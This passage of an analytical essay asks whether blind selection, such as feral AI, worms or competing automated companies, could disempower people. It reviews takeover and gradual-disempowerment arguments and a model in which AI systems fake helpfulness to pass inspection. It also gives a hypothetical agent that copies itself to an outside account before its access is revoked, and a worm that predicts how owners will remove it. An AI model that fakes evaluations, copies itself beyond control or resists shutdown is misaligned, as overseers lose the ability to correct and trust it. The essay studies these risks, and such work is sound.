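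The record is therefore mostly about human attackers and human defenders. This is somewhat reassuring, because human attackers can plan ahead and selection can't. But criminals usually want the computers they infect to keep working, and they fear arrest, which gives them reasons for restraint that feral software wouldn't share.

The closest precedent for competition over computing power is software that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines. It uses the owners' processing time and electricity, and some versions delete rival mining programs. Criminals have spread it for years without seriously threatening the world's supply of computing power. But here too, people wrote the software and collected the profits, and each program could do little besides mine and spread.

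### How fast is too fast?

Boudry allows one route to permanent defeat, an AI system that improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond. He finds this very implausible given how other evolutionary contests have gone. But feral AI might also outrun a response just by multiplying, without becoming more capable. Suppose it started with a millionth of the world's computing power, nobody opposed it, and its share doubled at a steady interval until it met limits. Under the logistic equation used for computer worms, it would reach 1% after about 13 doubling periods and half after about 20. If people noticed it only at 1%, they would have fewer than seven doubling periods before it reached half, which is more than six months if it doubles monthly and about a week if it doubles daily.

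Feral AI could hardly keep doubling every day for long. It would have to take over machines that people were paying for, and those owners would notice long before it held half the world's computing power. Each owner could also act without waiting for a global decision. This makes Boudry's arms race the likelier result of an early escape, because early feral AI would probably be small and dependent on human industry.

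His plan for winning that race relies on docile, domesticated AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. Its weak point is that the hunters would come from the same breeding process that Müller and colleagues distrust. If breeding has selected for systems that merely appear reliable, people may discover this only when they need the hunters to work.

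## Can a blind process win because people do not oppose it?

People may never oppose a blind process, so an arms race against it may never start. The leader in a game-theory model always wants to win, and slow governments usually start trying eventually, but other people may have reasons not to resist. They may profit from the process, as cattle smugglers did when they helped the screwworm past the barrier against it in Panama. They may come to depend on it, so that removing it would hurt them. Or resisting may burden each person more than it helps them because everyone shares the benefit, as when a doctor withholds an antibiotic to slow the spread of resistant bacteria.

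Hardly anyone wants more weeds, so these problems only weaken efforts to control weeds. AI is different because companies sell it and customers want it.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

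The protesters had different reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. Other users had spent months building their work around the model's quirks and lost that effort overnight. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts and concluded that a newer model may not replace the old one for the people who used it.

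GPT-4o was good at pleasing people, and some of them defended it without the model having to plan for that. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The case supports that warning, since GPT-4o gained six more months in ChatGPT with no evident plan to survive.

But the campaign only delayed the retirement. OpenAI could still end access on its own, and keeping an old model for a while probably cost it little. The posts came from people using the campaign's hashtag, so they don't show how many users agreed. The case also doesn't show that people would defend a system they believed to be dangerous. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment shortens the time in which companies and regulators can control a model's effects, and recommends clear notice and a period when both the old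 and new models are available. OpenAI's second attempt to retire the model included both, and it succeeded.

The campaign has continued. In October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. This would matter more than the campaign's earlier demands, because once people had copies, OpenAI could never withdraw the model again. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, describes similar complaints from a new group of users about the loss of GPT-5.6.

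### Getting what we can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a much larger failure of opposition in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best where success is easy to measure, because a system can try many things and keep whatever scores well. It can more easily reduce reported crimes than prevent crime, and more easily make people richer on paper than give them real control over resources. As AI improves, Christiano expects institutions to get much better at hitting measurable targets, until hitting them no longer gives people what they wanted. In his scenario, companies eventually make their profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.

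This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. For a while, people notice the problems and choose better measures. Later, that job becomes too complicated for them, so they give it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people really are getting richer, so sensible observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and they may never all agree that something is.

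In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because AI systems would be doing nearly all the work and would not want to go back.

The other half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence and understand the world well enough to hide that they do. They make themselves useful until a war or a serious cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from many systems failing at once. Because these systems would have strategic awareness, this half describes Carlsmith's worry more than a blind process.

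Several researchers objected in the discussion under Christiano's essay. Rohin Shah expected people to solve the measurement problem by default, because they could use more capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thought a half-controlled world would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose control completely. Christiano replied that he also thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing how things would go if they failed.

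People sometimes correct a bad measure quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. But the flattery was obvious and one company could fix it. Shulman's argument is weaker where the people who could reverse a change make money from it.

Richard Ngo questioned the half about influence-seekers, arguing that the systems with the most influence would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Wei Dai replied that military commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords at about the same time without much coordination. Whoever is right, Ngo's argument does not apply to systems without strategic awareness, because they would not know they had anything to lose.

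### Competition that nobody controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which competition between companies drives the loss of control. Software that can manage a company becomes available, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They give their human workers generous retirement packages and replace them, and they sell people excellent goods at very low prices.

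Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Countries with loose rules boom, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. It is hard to bring a legal case against companies that keep making things cheaper. When people finally agree that the companies are working against their survival, shutting them down would mean a civil war against both the companies and everyone who depends on them. The web of companies then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

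Critch tells the production web story three times, changing which jobs companies automate first and how banks respond, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the wanderer usually catches up. In the production web, competition removes whoever slows down, so shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would not be enough to stop the process.

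This process is not strictly blind, since some of the companies presumably understand power well enough to compete for it. But none of them needs to aim at ending human control, and the competition between them has no model of anything.

Christiano objected that Critch had not explained why the companies stop serving their owners. If an AI chief executive did what shareholders wanted, the company could invest and compete as hard as any other and still spend the proceeds on people. The AI could also warn the board about where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would have told the AI to stop checking in so often, because rivals were moving faster. Every board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

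The disagreement depends largely on how much human oversight costs. If oversight makes a company lose 1% of its size relative to its rivals every year, the company takes about 70 years to shrink to half its relative size, which is plenty of time to negotiate. At 20% a year, it takes about three years. Christiano thinks the cost of preserving human values is very small even in the long run. Critch agrees about the long run but thinks the cost is larger early on, when companies are automating quickly. Nobody has good measurements of this cost, and it could differ greatly between industries.

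### Losing the power to say no

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but at least as much because they need human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, so those that ruin their followers tend to disappear.

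If AI can do all of this work, people lose that leverage even if every AI system does what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens. Nobody has to scheme for this to happen, since companies want profit, states want security, and some people want less stigma around their relationships with AI, as some of GPT-4o's defenders did.

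Institutions may fail to check one another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. Companies can also use economic power to buy political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades. And people might feel little need to resist, because they could be living comfortably while their share of decisions shrank.

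The comparison with oil states partly supports this view but is also somewhat reassuring. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens, even though that dependence helped to create them. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the government.

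*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a chip shortage could stop the process while people still had leverage. But a pause would help only if people used it to regain control, and by then many might want the technology back as soon as possible.

### When selection favours helpful AI

These accounts describe how opposition might fail, but not how much human leverage is enough. Lo and Zhao calculate this with a model, although its numbers are illustrative.

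In the model, people help AI lineages recover from shared failures. A copy that helps people gives up a share *c* of the resources it could have used to multiply. After a failure, people restore each helpful copy with probability *s* and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*, so they make no mistakes when *s* is 1 and choose at random when it is 0.5.

Helping therefore works like insurance. If people restored only helpful copies, and copies could not restore themselves, a lineage that never helped would vanish at its first shared failure, however fast it had been growing. A lineage that always helped would be safe but slow. The long-run winner is usually a mixture, in which the share of helpful activity is

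*f = p/c − (1 − p) · (1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)*

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of the restoring ability that people provide. If the result is below zero, selection favours giving no help. The table gives the helpful share when *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%.

| How often people judge correctly | AI cannot restore itself | Self-repair is 10% of human repair | Self-repair is 20% of human repair |
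|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | under 1% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, people must judge correctly more than about 86% of the time, even if AI depends on them completely. Self-repair must stay below about 20% of human repair, even if people never make a mistake.

Some help from AI may also be too little for people to survive. Suppose that self-directed activity harms people as much as helpful activity benefits them, that AI's influence grows without limit, and that AI can outgrow people without their help. Then people survive only if at least half of all AI activity is helpful, and every entry in the table is well below half. The harm is again an assumption of the model, and so is the size of the benefit.

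When lineages can put resources into self-repair, selection favours whichever protection takes fewer resources, helping or self-repair, and eliminates the other. A small improvement in self-repair could therefore end the help abruptly.

### Why people might stop checking

Lo and Zhao imagine two inherited types of people: careful ones, who take the trouble to check, and careless ones, who restore AI copies at random. If careful people are right 95% of the time, then by the figures above at least 79% of the population must be careful before selection favours any helpful AI.

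If helpful AI benefits everyone equally, careless people gradually replace careful ones. Checking can survive if it gives careful people enough extra benefit, but only when many people already check. When few do, AI gives little help, so checking brings little reward and becomes even rarer.

Real people don't inherit their habits of oversight in this way, and they can change them within a lifetime. Governments also use taxes to fund many shared benefits, such as food inspection, and could fund AI inspection the same way. So the model is a poor forecast of what people will do, but it is better for showing why checking that relies on volunteers would be fragile.

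### Why harsher penalties can backfire

While people still control copying, they could also penalise unhelpful systems by allowing them fewer copies. Lo and Zhao consider evaluators who misjudge one system in ten. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and copying itself beyond human control by 20%. The table gives each type's growth compared with an unpenalised system that doesn't help.

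| Penalty for a system judged unhelpful | Openly self-directed | Really helpful | Faking | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 10% of its copies | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Loses 30% of its copies | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Loses 90% of its copies | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Faking help takes more resources than helping, but in the model fakers always pass inspection, while evaluators wrongly punish one in ten helpful systems. When the penalty is heavy, helpful systems lose more from these mistakes than they save by not faking. Helpful systems win only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

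This supports better evaluation more than leniency. If evaluators misjudged only one system in twenty, even the harshest penalty would favour real help over faking. But if most systems already fake being helpful, people may believe that most AI is helpful and relax the controls. The AI population would then turn out to be self-directed, although no system had planned a betrayal or changed its behaviour.

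### Why dependent AI cannot eliminate people in the model

AI copies that cannot restore themselves decline along with the people who repair them, so the copies do less harm and people recover. In one simulated run, the two populations rise and fall in turn. The result holds only if there is a limit on how much AI can affect human growth, and if human repair falls to zero as people disappear.

The model has no variable for who makes decisions, so it cannot represent the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people survive in large numbers but decide very little.

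People's numbers stop protecting them once AI can restore itself well enough to grow alone. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this case from the same starting point, varying only when the shared failures happened. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one run that went well for people, AI suffered five shared failures in the first human generation. In a run that went badly, it suffered only one, and AI multiplied before there were enough people for AI to gain by earning their help.

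## Would a process able to beat people still be blind?

A process that keeps beating people who resist might not stay blind for long. Opponents who keep changing their methods eventually make any fixed defence useless, which favours whatever can predict the next method. Modelling the opponent is a general way to predict, since a good model covers methods that nobody has used yet. Selection has produced modellers before, most clearly humans. A process that overcame every human countermeasure would therefore have come to model people, and probably power as well.

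If this is right, the containment claim is true but nearly trivial, because any process able to disempower people would no longer be blind.

But the argument applies only to processes that would have to out-adapt people over many rounds. The Slammer worm ran out of machines to infect in about ten minutes, which left no time for anything to evolve. And a process that nobody opposes gains nothing from being able to predict opponents.

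### Do changing opponents reward modelling?

Competition against opponents who respond sometimes selects for intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 small neural networks that played two repeated games against one another, including the prisoner's dilemma. Networks gained and lost nodes by mutation, and each extra node lowered a network's score. Larger networks could still do better because they could remember earlier rounds and respond to them. In one of the games, the spread of responsive networks strengthened selection for still larger ones, which McNally and colleagues call a Machiavellian arms race.

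Those networks had at most 20 such nodes, and remembering how someone has played falls far short of working out what would happen if one gained power. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, modelled reasoning closer to that. Two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot or to pass and let it double. Some simulated players reason up to four levels deep about what the other will do and what the other expects them to do. This reasoning evolved only in a limited form, and only when players sometimes made mistakes and waiting offered larger gains.

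Lenaerts and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Stahl in which deeper reasoners did no better than others who happened to choose the right action. This is a serious problem for the argument, because selection favors the right response however an organism arrives at it, and working out that response takes energy that a lucky mutant doesn't spend.

Changing opponents can also select for toughness instead of prediction. In Core War, a programming game, small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify such programs over several rounds, and each new program had to beat the champions of all earlier rounds. Programs evolved against a single opponent beat or tied only 28% of human-written programs on average. Over the rounds, the programs evolved against earlier champions became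 better at beating opponents they had never met.

The best programs tended to run many threads at once, so an opponent had to stop every thread to win. This strategy works without predicting anything. The language model that proposed changes to the programs may have understood the game, but the programs did not need to. However, their opponents were past champions that never changed, which made them easier to beat than people who respond.

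Planning may help only under particular conditions. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated prey trying to reach safety past a predator. Some prey planned by imagining up to 5,000 future states, while others repeated routes that had worked before. In open spaces and in very cluttered ones, habit did as well as planning. Planning did better where patches of cover alternated with open ground, and it helped more when the prey could see further. A bacterium can't sense an antibiotic from a distance, so it has little information to plan with.

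### What a capable agent has to know

A mathematical result seems to support the argument more strongly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

The proof shows how to extract that knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it, and the agent can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then see the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then see it open more than *k* times. A good agent presses blue when *k* is small and red when *k* is large. It switches at around 30, so we can work out the probability without looking inside the agent.

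If *p* is the true probability, the error in this estimate is at most

*√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

Here *n* is the number of steps in the goal, and *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. A goal with 100 pushes has 201 steps (one for the button and two for each push). If the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the estimate is within 5 percentage points. With 10,000 pushes, it is within half a percentage point.

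*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to environments that an agent can see only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Acting randomly therefore doesn't let such an agent avoid learning about its world.

This supports the idea that general competence requires a model, but it has limited implications for power. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not learn a model, and selection acts on immediate reproductive success. A competent agent can also remain ignorant of rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the possible error in the 100-push example is about three times that probability, so the agent could act as though it never happens. Shutdown might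 be such an event for a system that people have rarely tried to switch off.

The proof also assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, but people fighting a threat keep changing them. It shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The model doesn't have to cover much, either. Carlsmith says that self-driving cars plan without being able to answer questions about power, and Boudry makes a similar point about chess programs, which have become much stronger without becoming harder to control. But a narrow model leaves weaknesses for opponents to find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. One of the researchers then learned the exploiting program's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's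 help.

KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacking program still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo searched through 65,536 simulated continuations per move. This fits the view that narrow systems eventually lose to opponents who look for their weaknesses. But the attacking programs were narrow too, and they kept beating KataGo while its developer was responding to them, though people were also working on the attacking side.

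### Why pathogens have stayed mindless

Bacteria have been in arms races with their hosts and with viruses for billions of years without evolving anything like foresight. Their short generations may be part of the reason. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated populations that could evolve either a fixed trait or, at some loss of fitness, the ability to adjust the trait to current conditions. When conditions changed every generation, the ability to adjust spread. When conditions changed every 4,000 generations, the population evolved a new fixed trait after each change and lost the ability to adjust before the next.

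The median wild bacterium goes through 4,000 generations in about three years, and people introduce new classes of antibiotic far less often than that. Suppose that an ability to anticipate countermeasures slows growth by 1% per generation and helps only when a new countermeasure arrives. Over 4,000 generations, the ratio of bacteria with the ability to those without it falls by a factor of more than 10^17, so the ability disappears long before it could help. If only ten generations passed between countermeasures, the ratio would fall by about a tenth. The fast reproduction that makes a pathogen dangerous may therefore also prevent it from evolving foresight.

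Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, found something similar for learning. It evolved less readily in stable environments and in short-lived organisms, which can't afford to spend much of their lives exploring. (They note that earlier models disagree about how lifespan affects learning.)

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) takes the case against intelligence further. The longest-surviving lineages, such as cyanobacteria (roughly three billion years) and horseshoe crabs (about 450 million), have no general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

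This is good evidence that a lineage can persist without understanding anything, but much weaker evidence that it can win, since horseshoe crabs have lasted without ever overcoming an opponent that designed new ways to kill them. Klotz measures success by how long a lineage lasts and accepts that intelligence brings extraordinary power in the short term. The short term is what matters if the danger is losing control within decades.

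Human evolution shows that selection can produce strategists, but this took more than three billion years of life, and arms races may not have been the cause. The model in González-Forero (2024), *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, reproduces the growth of the human brain without direct selection for a larger one, because selection acted on other traits that were genetically linked to brain size. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* reports that difficult environments and accumulating culture drove the growth in this model, while competition and cooperation did not. If that is right, the human case is weak support for the idea that facing opponents leads to the ability to model them, but it does show that large changes in mental capacity can be a by-product of selection on other traits.

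### Why AI might be different

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strategically aware AI, and only one of them is about by-products.

The reason he trusts most is that awareness is useful. Planning with a model of the world works in complicated, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error, and people want AI to do business, military and political work of that kind. A system that understands who controls what will be better at it. This is also a reason to doubt that a blind process could disempower humanity, because selection works through trial and error, and there are no repeated attempts at taking over the world for it to act on. It can act on smaller contests, though, in one hospital or one company's network at a time.

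Carlsmith's second reason is that the cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one system to have a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation.

Awareness could also appear without anyone intending it. A system trained only to predict text might develop internal planning because planning improves its predictions. It might infer something strategically important from information that seemed harmless, or several simple systems might form a planner when they interact.

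He is cautious about this. People have often been wrong to predict that AI will need the abilities humans use for a task, and squirrels store nuts for winter without much apparent planning. He says it would be substantially reassuring if strategically aware systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. In 2026, METR found that AI agents were much weaker at strategic judgement than at easily checked work, which suggests that awareness doesn't come automatically with other skills. But these agents did not lack strategic judgement entirely, and they could already describe their own situation in words.

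### Knowing about power and using the knowledge

A system built on a language model can probably answer Carlsmith's two test questions, about gaining computing power and avoiding shutdown. It meets his definition of strategic awareness only if it also uses those answers when it makes plans.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. When asked what would happen if the administrator revoked its access, it explains that its work would stop unless it had a copy of itself running elsewhere. Then it learns that the administrator will revoke its access at midnight. If it carries on with its backups until then, its knowledge of shutdown has not affected its actions. If it first sets up a copy of itself on an outside account so that it can finish the backups, it has used that knowledge.

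The definition depends on whether an agent uses its knowledge in planning, because the danger depends on that too. Carlsmith expects systems to seek power when their planning leads them to conclude that power would help, and knowledge they don't use in planning can't lead them there. If an agent doesn't use its knowledge in planning, people can also predict its behavior without considering what it knows. If it does, they have to expect it to prepare for countermeasures.

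This suggests testing a system by changing what it believes about its shutdown and seeing whether its plans change. But the system could also change its behaviour because it suspects a test, and frontier models do sometimes recognise tests. Recognising a test isn't strategic awareness by itself, since a language model might know that it is being tested and behave no differently.

A bacterium is very far from strategic awareness because it would first have to evolve a way of representing the world. A language model already has one, so it may lack only a link between its knowledge and its plans. The 2026 prototype worm prompted its model for ways to break into the next machine. A version that also prompted the model to predict how the owners would try to remove it, and acted on the prediction, would come close to meeting the definition of strategic awareness.

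Selection could make such versions common. Suppose 60% of the copies that ask this question survive each clean-up, compared with 40% of the others. If the copies that ask start as one in a million, they become the majority after 35 clean-ups. The extra queries would slow them down a little, but the worm already runs the model, so it doesn't face the burden that keeps foresight from evolving in bacteria. Foresight might still never spread if copies that hide well without it survive just as often, as in Stahl's result.

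### A rival or a stage

Power-seeking without strategic awareness may be a way for people to lose that is separate from the strategically aware kind, in which whatever defeats them never understands them. Pathogens are the best example. If mirror bacteria escaped and nothing could stop them, they would not need to learn anything about people. Critch's competition between automated companies could be another example.

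Blind power-seeking may instead be a stage on the way to the aware kind. For example, AI systems built on language models might first spread because they copy well and later become able to plan against removal. People would then have limited time to contain such a system. They might be able to remove it while it was blind, but the longer it survived, the more chances its copies would have to start using what they know.

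On this reading, a blind process that merely persists deserves more attention than its harm alone would justify. A worm that quietly occupied a few thousand machines would be a nuisance if its copies could only spread. If they carried a capable language model, removing the last few thousand copies would matter much more, and people would have to do it without knowing whether any copy had already begun to plan.
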